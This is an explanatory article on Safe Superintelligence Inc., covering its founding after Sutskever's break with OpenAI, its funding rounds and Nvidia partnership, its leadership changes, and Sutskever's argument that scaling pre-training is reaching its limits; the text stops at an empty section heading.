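# Safe Superintelligence Inc.: its plan, funding, leadership and approach to safety

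## Why the lab was founded and what it promised

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is an American artificial intelligence company with offices in Palo Alto, California, and Tel Aviv. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded it in June 2024, a month after Sutskever left his post as chief scientist of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They said the company would build one product, a safe superintelligence, and sell nothing until it was built. By mid-November 2026 it had released no model, product or paper.

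Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) includes economic, scientific and military ability among those fields, and argues that such an AI with the wrong goals would be lethal. Superintelligence goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine about as capable as a person across most tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. A frontier lab needs enormous amounts of it, so much about SSI depends on who funds it.

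Sutskever had been near the centre of the field for twelve years when he started the company. In 2012, as a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, he built AlexNet, a neural network for recognising what is in a picture, with Alex Krizhevsky and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. Its success turned much of AI research towards large networks trained on a lot of data. At Google he worked with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le on sequence-to-sequence learning, in which a network reads one string of symbols and writes another, for example turning an English sentence into French. He co-founded OpenAI at the end of 2015 and, as chief scientist, oversaw the research behind the GPT models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT. In July 2023 he and Jan Leike took charge of a new OpenAI team, Superalignment, which was to find ways for people to keep control of machines far more capable than themselves.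 OpenAI pledged 20% of its existing compute to the work and hoped to finish in four years, according to Fortune (2024).

### The break with OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Three days later, Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported that he was threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Altman returned as chief executive within the week. Sutskever gave up his board seat, dropped out of public view, and announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI.

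He explained the vote in public only under oath, after Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, sued the company over its change from a non-profit to a business. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records his testimony of 1 October 2025, in which he said he had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought Altman should be fired. He had been considering this for at least a year and waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He also wrote a memo criticizing OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

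At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever repeated the charge and added that such conduct does not help a company reach any ambitious aim, safe AGI among them. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports this testimony and describes him as collecting evidence for about a year. His account in the deposition was looser: he had thought about Altman's removal for a year or more, which he declined to call planning because it had not seemed feasible, and the directors had then asked him for screenshots.

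Most or all of those screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever conceded in the deposition that he had not checked her accounts with the people they concerned, saying it "didn't occur to me". One section of the memo dealt with whether the model GPT-4 Turbo should go through an internal safety review. Sutskever had thought he knew Altman's position on that, but in hindsight he had not known it. He did not withdraw the accusation of lying, but said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Altman took the stand the day after Sutskever and defended his honesty (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

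Sutskever's reversal is easier to explain, because he feared OpenAI would collapse. Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's whole staff, and most of them threatened to go. *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026) quotes his testimony that without Altman's return "the company would be destroyed". He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He also called the process that led to the firing rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

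Journalists have more often described the dispute as one over safety and money. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) describes an ideological dispute in which Sutskever wanted a cautious non-profit and Altman wanted a business. Fortune (2025), drawing on excerpts from a book, reported that the launch of ChatGPT set off a rush of funding that Sutskever could no longer control and that strengthened Altman's position. Shortly before SSI launched, Hinton also told Bloomberg that people like Sutskever wanted significant resources for safety and people like Altman did not. Under oath, however, Sutskever talked mainly about lying and bad management. Both accounts can be true, and they overlap in episodes like the GPT-4 Turbo review, but the safety account doesn't easily explain Sutskever's reaction to a proposed merger with Anthropic, the lab that former OpenAI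 staff had founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. When the board discussed the merger on the weekend after the firing, he was "very unhappy" about the idea. Asked why, he said only that he didn't want it.

His reasons for leaving are similarly ambiguous. Leike resigned at almost the same time and complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" (Associated Press, *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*). Leike also accused OpenAI of breaking the promise of 20% of its compute (Hetzner, 2024, *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*). Sutskever made neither complaint. His farewell post expressed confidence that OpenAI, under Altman, would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and in the deposition he explained that he had "a big new vision" which seemed to him a better fit for a separate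 company. He described SSI's purpose as "a new and different kind of research". He did have a reason to avoid criticizing OpenAI in public, since he still owned a stake in it that he valued at about $7 billion in May 2026. That stake also makes his testimony against its chief executive hard to dismiss as self-serving. The usual description of SSI as a protest against OpenAI's neglect of safety is therefore a plausible inference from what people around Sutskever said, but he himself has described the company as a place to try a research idea.

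### The founding statement

Gross brought money and contacts to the new company. He had co-founded the start-up Cue and led AI work at Apple (Yeung, 2024, *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever announces new startup to tackle safe superintelligence*). Computing's *Ilya Sutskever forms new AI startup to pursue 'safe superintelligence'* describes him as a serial investor in AI. He left the new company for Meta a year later. Levy had been a researcher at OpenAI, and the launch coverage included little else about him.

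On 19 June 2024 the three men published a statement of a little over 200 words on Safe Superintelligence's otherwise bare website. They opened by asserting, without argument, that superintelligence "is within reach". They then announced "the world's first straight-shot SSI lab", with "one goal and one product", meaning that it would go directly to a safe superintelligence without selling weaker systems on the way. Sutskever told Bloomberg, in an interview quoted in GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, that the company "will not do anything else up until then". This is the easiest of the launch promises to check, because SSI would break it by selling a chatbot or a coding assistant.

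The founders next said they approach safety and capabilities "in tandem", as technical problems to be solved through engineering and scientific breakthroughs. They did not say how this would work from day to day. Superalignment, by contrast, was a separate team at OpenAI with its own allotment of compute, which it had to compete for with everyone else at the company. Working in tandem presumably means that the people who make the system more capable are also responsible for making it safe, so nobody can take resources from one job for the other. This is also a narrow idea of safety, since the founders did not mention outside testing, regulators, publication, or a board with the power to stop the work.

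The founders also promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Taken literally, this means capabilities have to wait if safety research goes slowly. To follow that rule, a lab would need a way to judge how advanced its safety methods are relative to a system it has not yet built. The founders did not name a measure, a threshold or a person to decide. A remark Sutskever made that September makes the promise even harder to interpret. In an interview quoted in CTech's *Ilya Sutskever*, he compared SSI's research to climbing a new mountain, said that everything known about AI would change at the top, and added that "at that point, the most important superintelligence safety work will take place". He may have meant only that safety methods for today's models will not carry over to whatever SSI builds. But if the most important safety work starts only at that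 point, it is unclear in what sense safety would be ahead of capabilities before then.

The founders also said in the statement that they wanted a "lean, cracked team" (cracked is slang for extremely skilled) that would work on superintelligence "and nothing else". They counted freedom from "management overhead or product cycles" among the benefits of this focus. They chose Palo Alto and Tel Aviv because they had "deep roots" in both places and could recruit there; Sutskever grew up in Jerusalem. They claimed that their business model left safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures" and that their investors were "aligned" with the goal, but they did not name any investors or describe the business model.

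### The straight shot as a business design

The plan hardly amounted to a business model. A lab without products has no customers, so it has no release dates to meet, no support staff to hire, and no reason to answer a rival's launch with one of its own. It can put all its researchers and compute into one problem, and it can drop a failing line of work without breaking a contract. It also has no revenue. Salaries for a small team are modest, but a small team can use as many chips as a large one, and investors have to pay for those chips in the hope of a distant return.

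SSI therefore depends wholly on its investors' patience. Investors in an ordinary start-up can judge its progress every few months from sales figures, but SSI's investors have to rely on the founders' reputations and whatever the lab chooses to show them. If they lose faith, the company has no smaller business to fall back on. The founders' promise covers only "short-term" pressure. SSI will still face pressure at its next funding round, which may well come when it has a system that is impressive enough to sell but not yet demonstrably safe.

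OpenAI, by contrast, took a commercial route while Sutskever was there. It began as a non-profit, then created a for-profit arm "to pay the bills" for its compute, as Altman put it in a remark Hetzner quotes. Investors such as Microsoft accepted a cap on their returns, and the non-profit board kept formal control. Anthropic sells its Claude models and has also taken billions of dollars from Google and Amazon. The reasoning is that frontier research costs far more than donors or patient backers will reliably supply, so customers of today's model have to help pay for the next one. Sales also give investors evidence that the research works. On this view, a lab that earns nothing risks running out of money before it reaches its goal, in which case its caution would make no difference.

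That argument has merit, but revenue has not freed OpenAI from its investors. Reuters reported in May 2026 that it was still raising billions for computing capacity ahead of a possible stock market listing. Customers also bring the pressures that Leike complained about. OpenAI's board, which was supposed to be able to overrule commercial interests, removed the chief executive but had to take him back within a week because the staff and Microsoft were prepared to leave it with an empty company. Sutskever saw this from the inside and had reason to think that a charter clause would not withstand the commercial pressure created by a successful product. SSI avoids that problem by having no product, but its founding statement does not rule out the same pressure from investors.

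Commentators noticed the gap at once. Hetzner wrote that it was unclear how the founders would build a safe superintelligence while also covering their costs and earning their investors a return, and noted that they had not said whether SSI would cap profits as OpenAI had. Computing called the line about commercial pressures "perhaps telling", given OpenAI's history, and could find no public information about any investor. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, hoped that the new company would be "more safe than OpenAI is open" (Gruber, 2024).

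Gross told Bloomberg that of all the problems the company faced, "raising capital is not going to be one of them". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #69* that a team like this one very plausibly didn't need a product, and he considered the lack of one an improvement on earlier labs. But he objected to the founding of yet another company to build superintelligence, by people who he wrote had said nothing meaningful about how they would make it safe. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, asking "What's the alignment plan?" and complaining that SSI had so far said nothing that previous labs had not.

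Gross was right about raising money. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) noted that SSI had no revenue, yet investors were preparing to value it at more than $30 billion. By August 2026 it had raised about $7 billion, according to Globes. Investors' patience is harder to judge. Globes also reported that some backers were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, but this is weak evidence, because it named no source and the same article passes on rumours of an imminent model launch. Still, a company whose only income is its investors' money can expect such pressure.

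## How the lab is funded, equipped and led

SSI has raised money from investors at least three times. It announced the first and third investments, but gave no valuation for either and no amount for the third. It never announced the second. Most of the reported figures therefore come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### The three rounds

On 4 September 2024, SSI said it had raised $1 billion in cash from the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global and SV Angel, and from NFDG, an investment partnership that SSI co-founder Gross ran with Nat Friedman. SSI declined to share its valuation, but sources close to the matter put it at $5 billion, according to a Reuters story in Business Day (2024). The company had ten employees. Its regular for-profit structure suggests that it does not cap investors' returns the way OpenAI did.

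SSI's valuation then rose fast. In early February 2025, four sources described early talks at a valuation of at least $20 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion*. Eleven days later, *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup* (Nolan, 2025) put the figure above $30 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported $30 billion in March, and by April the valuation was $32 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Greenoaks. These last two figures may describe the same deal, before and after adding $2 billion of new money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the chip maker Nvidia had also invested, according to Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. For comparison, Anthropic, which already had paying customers, was finalizing a round at $60 billion that February.

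SSI, Alphabet and Nvidia all declined to comment in April 2025, and the list of updates on SSI's website doesn't mention the round. But later statements make the round fairly certain. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that SSI had been raising money at a $32 billion valuation, and the company has since named Greenoaks as an investor.

SSI and Nvidia announced the third investment, along with a long-term partnership, on 27 July 2026. In their joint press release (NVIDIA, 2026), they called Nvidia's investment "substantial" but gave no figure. A person briefed on the deal put it at $5 billion in equity, according to Seetharaman's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (2026), and Bloomberg had already reported the same amount. eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) reports that TechCrunch's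 source would say only that it was multiple billions of dollars.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Investors | What SSI confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion (sources) | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel, NFDG | Amount and investors |
| March–April 2025 | $2 billion in most reports, $6 billion in one | $30–32 billion (sources) | Greenoaks (lead), Alphabet, Nvidia and others | Nothing at the time; Sutskever later gave the $32 billion figure |
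| July 2026 | $5 billion (sources) | None published | Nvidia | The investment, but not its size |

No valuation from 2026 has been made public. On the day of the Nvidia deal, Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, and other reporters gave the company's valuation as $32 billion, but that figure was from the previous year. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia* noted that neither company disclosed a new one.

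### Why the totals disagree

CTech gives two different totals for what SSI had raised before the Nvidia deal. One article on the deal puts the total at about $7 billion, while *Nvidia makes major investment in Ilya Sutskever’s $32 billion AI startup* puts it at more than $3 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) attributes the higher figure to the data firm PitchBook, which is probably CTech's source too. PitchBook's figure excludes Nvidia's new money, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026).

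The two totals seem to differ because reports disagree on how much the unannounced 2025 round raised. The Decoder reported $2 billion, while TipRanks' *Alphabet, Nvidia Bet on OpenAI Co-Founder Sutskever’s $32B AI Startup* gives a figure of $6 billion. Adding the first $1 billion raised gives totals of $3 billion and $7 billion.

The lower total, $3 billion, is better supported because Sutskever himself gave it in the Patel interview. PitchBook may have counted money raised after the interview, but nobody has described such a round. With Nvidia's reported $5 billion, SSI would have raised about $8 billion by August 2026, or about $12 billion if PitchBook is right. Globes' figure of $7 billion that month matches PitchBook's, so it probably excludes Nvidia's latest money.

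### What the investors bought

An investor's share of a company is the amount invested divided by the company's valuation after the investment. If SSI's reported valuations include the new money, first-round investors bought 20% of the company. On the same assumption, second-round investors bought about 6% at a $32 billion valuation if they invested $2 billion, or about 19% if they invested $6 billion.

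The size of Nvidia's stake depends on SSI's valuation in the deal, which nobody has published. If SSI was still worth $32 billion just before the deal, Nvidia's $5 billion bought 13.5% of a company then worth $37 billion. The actual stake is probably smaller, since Sutskever had little reason to sell at last year's price just as he was saying publicly that his research was ready to scale. At a valuation of $100 billion, $5 billion would have bought 5%.

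Assuming that SSI sold only new shares and only in these rounds, the figures leave the founders and staff with about 65% of the company, or about 56% using the larger estimate for 2025. Either way, outside investors would hold a minority and could not outvote everyone else. This is only a rough guide to control, because founders and investors often hold shares with different voting rights, and SSI has not said what voting rights its shares carry or who sits on its board.

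In September 2024, SSI had ten employees and was valued at $500 million for each of them. By early 2025 it had about 20 staff and a valuation of $32 billion, or $1.6 billion each. At 50 staff, the same valuation comes to $640 million each. Reuters reported that Sutskever's reputation and the promise of a novel approach attracted the investors. It's hard to see what else could have, since the company had no sales or published results.

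SSI's headcount is known only approximately. CTech wrote of "only a few dozen people" in July 2026, while Globes put the number at more than 50 a month later. 智东西 found 33 people on LinkedIn who listed SSI as their employer, a figure best treated as a minimum.

### From Google's chips to Nvidia's

SSI presumably spends most of its money on compute, which Gross was initially responsible for. In September 2024, SSI planned to work with cloud providers and chip companies but had not chosen any.

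SSI first chose Google, whose cloud division announced in April 2025 that it would sell the lab access to its tensor processing units (TPUs). Google designed these chips for AI work and originally kept them for itself. Most AI developers preferred graphics processing units (GPUs), a more general kind of chip, and Nvidia's GPUs held over 80% of the AI chip market. Two sources told Reuters that SSI was mainly using TPUs for its research. It continued to do so until the Nvidia deal, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026).

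The 2026 partnership gives SSI access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI hardware, which reached full production that month. SSI said the investment would let it "10x our compute in the next 12 months", or by about July 2027. Outsiders can't convert this into a number of chips, because SSI has never said how much compute it had. Neither company said whether SSI would keep using Google's TPUs. Sutskever called the move a "big bet on the Vera Rubin platform", which suggests that SSI will now rely mainly on Nvidia's systems.

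A year earlier he had sounded satisfied with SSI's resources. "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do," he wrote to staff and investors in July 2025. In the Patel interview that November, he explained why SSI could manage on a smaller budget than its rivals. He said they spend much of their computing budget on inference, meaning running finished models for customers. They also need engineers and salespeople for their products, and their researchers spend time on product features. After these expenses, he argued, the gap in what is left for research is much smaller than it appears from the headlines. He added that a lab with a new idea doesn't need the largest computer in the world to test it.

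The accounting is sound, but it leaves out what customers pay. OpenAI took in nearly $4 billion in 2024 and forecast $11.6 billion for 2025, according to Reuters, so its products earn back at least part of what it spends on them. The second half of the argument also applies only to an early stage. Building a superintelligence may be expensive even if testing the idea behind it is cheap. Only eight months after the interview, SSI wanted ten times the compute, writing, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." This fits what Sutskever had said, but it means that SSI will now have costs more like its competitors', without their income.

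### Nvidia as shareholder and supplier

Critics of Nvidia's many investments in AI companies object that it is financing its own customers. eWeek raised this objection about the SSI deal without naming the critics, and Globes thought it likely that Nvidia would get its money back through purchases of its processors. If SSI spends the whole $5 billion on Nvidia's systems, the cash returns to Nvidia as revenue, and Nvidia keeps the shares. In effect, it has paid for them with hardware that costs much less to make than Nvidia charges. The danger for Nvidia's shareholders is that Nvidia's own money is then funding part of the demand for its chips. If the AI boom ends, Nvidia loses orders and the value of its stakes at the same time.

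Other deals tie Nvidia's investment to purchases of its hardware more openly. In March 2026, Nvidia invested in Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, and Thinking Machines agreed in the same deal to buy billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware (SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes ‘significant’ investment in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026)). In September 2025, NVIDIA (2025) announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI put each gigawatt of Nvidia systems into service. SSI and Nvidia have published no such purchase commitment, so it is a reasonable guess, but not confirmed, that SSI spends some of Nvidia's investment on Nvidia hardware.

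Other companies besides Nvidia also invest in AI labs they supply. In April 2025, Alphabet was both selling chips to SSI and buying its shares, and Reuters noted that Amazon and Google had done the same with Anthropic, and Microsoft with OpenAI.

The companies gave other reasons for the deal in a press release that Nvidia published. They said Nvidia decided to invest after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research", and that they would work together on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, cited Sutskever's record, starting with AlexNet, and said he looked forward to "new breakthroughs".

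Nvidia employs many people who could judge such research, and their look at it is the nearest thing to an outside review that SSI has had. It is still weak evidence for anyone else, because Nvidia gains from selling the computers whether or not the idea works. Two people also told Seetharaman that the deal came together within weeks. SiliconANGLE wrote that Nvidia had credited SSI with "a number of significant research milestones", but the press release lists none. The circular financing matters less for SSI, which gets the chips either way. But SSI gives up some independence, because the same company now supplies much of its money and most of its new hardware.

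### Who runs the company

For about the first year, the three founders divided the work between business and research. Gross was chief executive and handled computing power and fundraising. Sutskever was chief scientist and Levy was principal scientist.

In the first half of 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to buy SSI. Neowin's *Ilya Sutskever officially named Safe Superintelligence CEO, shuts down acquisition rumors* recounts press reports from mid-June that Sutskever turned Meta down and that Meta then made an offer to Gross. Sutskever confirmed the outline to Patel that November. He said that he refused Meta's bid, which came while SSI was raising money at a $32 billion valuation, and that Gross was the only person to leave SSI for Meta.

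Gross left on 29 June 2025, and Sutskever announced it on 3 July in a note to staff and investors that SSI (2025) posted on its website. Some accounts date the departure to June and others to July. Sutskever wrote that Gross's time at the company "has been winding down", so Gross had presumably been stepping back before then. Sutskever thanked him for his "early contributions" and did not mention Meta. He referred only to "rumors of companies looking to acquire us" and said he was flattered by their attention.

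Gross was warmer in public, posting that "the company's future is very bright, and I expect miracles to follow," according to CTech's *I expect miracles*. He joined Meta's new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and went on to lead Meta Compute, which expands Meta's computing infrastructure. He had done much the same work at SSI on a far smaller scale. Meta also gained a stake in his venture business, NFDG, which had invested in SSI in 2024. Meta had failed to buy SSI, but it may have acquired a small indirect interest in the company this way, depending on which of NFDG's holdings the stake covers.

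In the same note, Sutskever announced that he was "now formally CEO", that Levy was president, and that the technical team "continues to report to me". This changed little for the researchers but more for the company, because the man in charge of the science now also answered to the investors. SSI had lost the founder who knew most about raising money, but a year later it raised what was reportedly its largest sum. It also became more dependent on Sutskever. Investors had backed SSI largely because of him, and no one outside knows who would direct the research if he left.

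Levy is the obvious candidate to have taken over some of Gross's work with money and chips, since the technical staff report to Sutskever, but this is a guess. Little is publicly known about him. He led a team at OpenAI working on optimisation, the methods that adjust a model's internal numbers during training to reduce its errors. Before that he took a doctorate at Stanford, where he published on optimisation and on learning from private data. Jackson (2025) reported his promotion from principal scientist to president, but SSI has not explained what its president does. In a post about the Nvidia deal, he wrote that "a small, cracked team operates a big computer", and that the computer had just got bigger.

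The July 2026 press release still calls Sutskever chief executive and describes him and Levy as the company's leaders. No change in their roles had become public by early December 2026.

### Whether the insulation has held

The founders promised to keep their work insulated from short-term commercial pressure. SSI's refusal of Meta's offer is the best evidence that they meant it, since a sale would have brought shareholders an early payout. SSI had already told investors not to expect short-term windfalls, Reuters reported in February 2025. Nvidia also knew when it invested that SSI had no product to sell.

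But Gross, then SSI's chief executive, had also given investors a rough timetable. In September 2024 he told Reuters that SSI wanted backers who would support "a couple of years doing R&D" before it brought its product to market. Taken literally, that period ended in the autumn of 2026, so an investor could now fairly ask about a product.

This gives some plausibility to the unsourced report in Globes that investors were pressing Sutskever for progress towards a launch. The venture firms it names, such as Sequoia and Greenoaks, have a motive because they eventually have to return the money they manage to their own investors. It is odd that the report also names Nvidia, which had added a reported $5 billion to its 2025 investment only a month before and earns money from SSI's research as soon as SSI buys chips. Alphabet also earns money from that research for as long as SSI rents its TPUs.

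Nvidia's money probably eased whatever pressure there was by giving SSI a large new reserve, but it also committed the company to much higher spending. A lab of 50 people on modest hardware could have operated for years on $3 billion. With ten times the compute, SSI may have to ask its investors for more money much sooner, and by then they will expect results from the larger computer.

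## Sutskever's argument that scaling alone is not enough

Sutskever has not disclosed the technical idea SSI is working on, but he has explained why he thinks the field needs a new one. In a December 2024 conference talk, he argued that the method behind ChatGPT and its rivals was running out of data. In a November 2025 interview, he argued that the method also produces systems that learn much less well than people do.

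### How pre-training and scaling work

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. During pre-training, its developers have it predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right tokens more likely. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer is the token that comes next in the text. A network that learns to do this well also picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason.

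Scaling means making a known recipe bigger, with more parameters, more data and more compute. Researchers track progress through the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts text. A common approximation is:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate the other constants from experiments, so a company can estimate how much a bigger model will lower the loss before paying for it. If b is 0.3, for example, ten times as much data halves the last term. But if a shortage of data stops D from growing, that term stops shrinking, however many parameters and chips the company adds.

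Sutskever did as much as anyone to establish this recipe. When Patel interviewed him earlier, during his time at OpenAI, Patel headed one section "New ideas are overrated". But by April 2023 Sutskever had said, in Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023), that much of the progress up to GPT-3 had come from scaling and that things would now "change a little bit" because large training runs now needed more time and infrastructure. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued.

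### The NeurIPS talk

Sutskever made the case at greater length on 13 December 2024 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in Vancouver. He was there to accept a "Test of Time" award for his 2014 paper with Vinyals and Le, according to Reuters' *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024).

That paper, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014), addressed translation, which was awkward for neural networks because most of them needed inputs and outputs of a fixed size. It used two networks that processed sequences one step at a time and carried information forward. The first converted an English sentence into 8,000 numbers. The second started from those numbers and generated a French sentence word by word, basing each word on the ones before it, until it produced an end marker. Training on 12 million sentence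 pairs took about ten days on eight GPUs. Feeding in the English words backwards, which put the start of each sentence close to the start of its translation, helped a great deal.

Five of these systems working together scored 34.8 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a human one. A standard system that translated phrase by phrase scored 33.3, and the best system of the time scored 37.0. The result mattered because a fairly simple, barely tuned network had beaten an established kind of system and had obvious room for improvement.

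Sutskever began the talk by revisiting his slides from 2014, according to the transcript in *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*. He had claimed then that a network with ten layers could do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. He had reasoned that biological neurons are slow, so the brain has time for only a few steps in that interval, and an artificial network could copy them. He had concluded that a very large network trained on a very large dataset was bound to succeed. He now called that conclusion arguably the beginning of the scaling hypothesis, and credited it with the age of pre-training that followed. He also admitted that the best learning algorithms need about as many data points as they have parameters, and that people do better.

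Sutskever then said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", a line that made the news. He argued that computing power keeps growing through better chips, better algorithms and larger clusters, but data does not, because "we have but one internet". He compared data to fossil fuel and said the field had reached "peak data", though the existing data would still take it quite far.

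The comparison slightly overstates how fixed the supply of data is. People write new text every day, companies hold a lot of data that is not on the public web, and developers can get more out of old text by filtering it better or training on it more than once. But none of this adds usable data as fast as the supply of chips grows, so the basic argument holds. It implies that returns from this one training method will diminish, and that the timing depends on how much developers can get from the data they have.

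Sutskever listed three candidates for what comes next, and presented them as other people's ideas:

- agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own
- synthetic data, meaning training material that models generate (he said that working out what this should mean was a big challenge)
- more computation when answering, as in OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it replies

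He called them all "very good things to do", but he seemed more interested in a graph he had once seen at the same conference. It plotted the brain mass of mammals against their body mass on logarithmic scales, where a straight line means that one quantity grows as a fixed power of the other. Most mammals, including the non-human primates, fall close to one line. The hominids (here, humans and extinct relatives such as the Neanderthals) follow a line with a different slope. He said this was an example in biology of another way to scale, and that AI researchers had been scaling just the first thing they had learned to scale.

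*An observation on self-play*, a commentary on the talk, describes this slide as "oddly lodged in the middle". The slide makes more sense next to the loss formula. More data and parameters move a model along a curve whose exponents stay the same, whereas Sutskever was hoping for a recipe with better exponents, so that each extra token or chip would bring a larger gain. The graph is only an analogy, so it gives no reason to think that such a recipe exists for neural networks and doesn't show how to find one.

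Sutskever ended with superintelligence, which he expected to be different in kind from current models. He said current models did extraordinarily well on tests but were "strangely unreliable" and only very slightly agentic. He expected future systems to be truly agentic, to reason, to understand things from limited data and to stop getting confused. He thought they might also be self-aware, because a useful model of the world includes oneself. He added that he was not saying how or when this would happen.

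He also predicted that systems would become less predictable as they reasoned more. Earlier deep learning mostly copied human intuition, the judgements people make in a tenth of a second, so people could usually guess what it would do. Reasoning takes many steps and can reach conclusions nobody expected, and he pointed out that the best chess programs surprise even the best human players. The chess example also limits this unpredictability to the program's moves. A grandmaster can still safely predict that the program will win, because everyone knows its goal.

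An audience member then asked how humanity could create the right incentives to build AI with the freedoms people have. Sutskever said people should be thinking about such questions, but he didn't feel confident answering this one because it seemed to call for some top-down structure like a government. When the questioner suggested cryptocurrency, he declined to comment. He did say it would be "not a bad end result" if AIs wanted only to coexist with people and to have rights, and that "maybe that will be fine", but he then backed away because things were so unpredictable. Accounts that have him calling for AI rights overstate this exchange, since he described an outcome he could live with and did not argue that AIs would deserve rights.

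Another questioner asked whether language models generalise, meaning whether they do well on problems unlike those in their training data. Sutskever answered that they do to some degree, but probably not as well as people. He also said that the standards for generalisation had risen enormously. Years ago, a translation program was considered to generalise if it could handle a phrase that was not literally in its data. Now people ask whether a model that does well in a mathematics competition has merely seen similar ideas discussed on an internet forum.

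### The interview with Patel

Sutskever made that answer the centre of his argument in the Patel interview of 25 November 2025. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he said, calling this the most fundamental problem.

Sutskever divided the recent history of AI into two periods. From roughly 2012 to 2020, researchers tried things to see what worked, and from roughly 2020 to 2025, they scaled. In his view, companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money, whereas nobody can promise that research will find anything. As a result, everyone did the same thing, and the industry ended up with more companies than ideas. He agreed that making everything 100 times larger would make a difference, but he did not think it would transform everything. He therefore thought the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers".

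Sutskever drew partly on history to argue that a lab can test a new idea on modest hardware. He said that AlexNet ran on two GPUs and that "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 for any experiment. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. The age of research and the age of scaling are therefore less distinct than his account suggests, because researchers need scale to find out which ideas work.

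#### Test scores and the two students

As evidence that models generalise poorly, Sutskever pointed to the gap between their test scores and their usefulness. He gave the example of a user asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model apologises and introduces a new bug. When the user points that out, it apologises again and brings back the old one.

Sutskever suspected that the way developers use reinforcement learning (RL), the training stage that usually follows pre-training, contributes to the gap between models' test scores and their usefulness. In RL, a model attempts a task, a person or a program grades the result, and an algorithm makes the steps that led to good results more likely. Pre-training used all the available data, but developers have to choose the tasks for RL. They want good test scores at launch, so they may choose tasks that resemble the tests, perhaps without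 meaning to. If the model also generalises poorly, its scores will rise much faster than its usefulness.

To illustrate this, he imagined two students who take up competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the student with less practice would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every problem ever set and then generate more.

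The comparison explains little. When Patel asked what the quick student had, Sutskever could only call it the "it" factor. Patel also suggested that pre-training might be like 10,000 hours of practice, which the model gets without extra effort because the material is already in the data. If so, pre-training and RL have the same weakness, and choosing better RL tasks would not fix it.

#### Value functions and emotions

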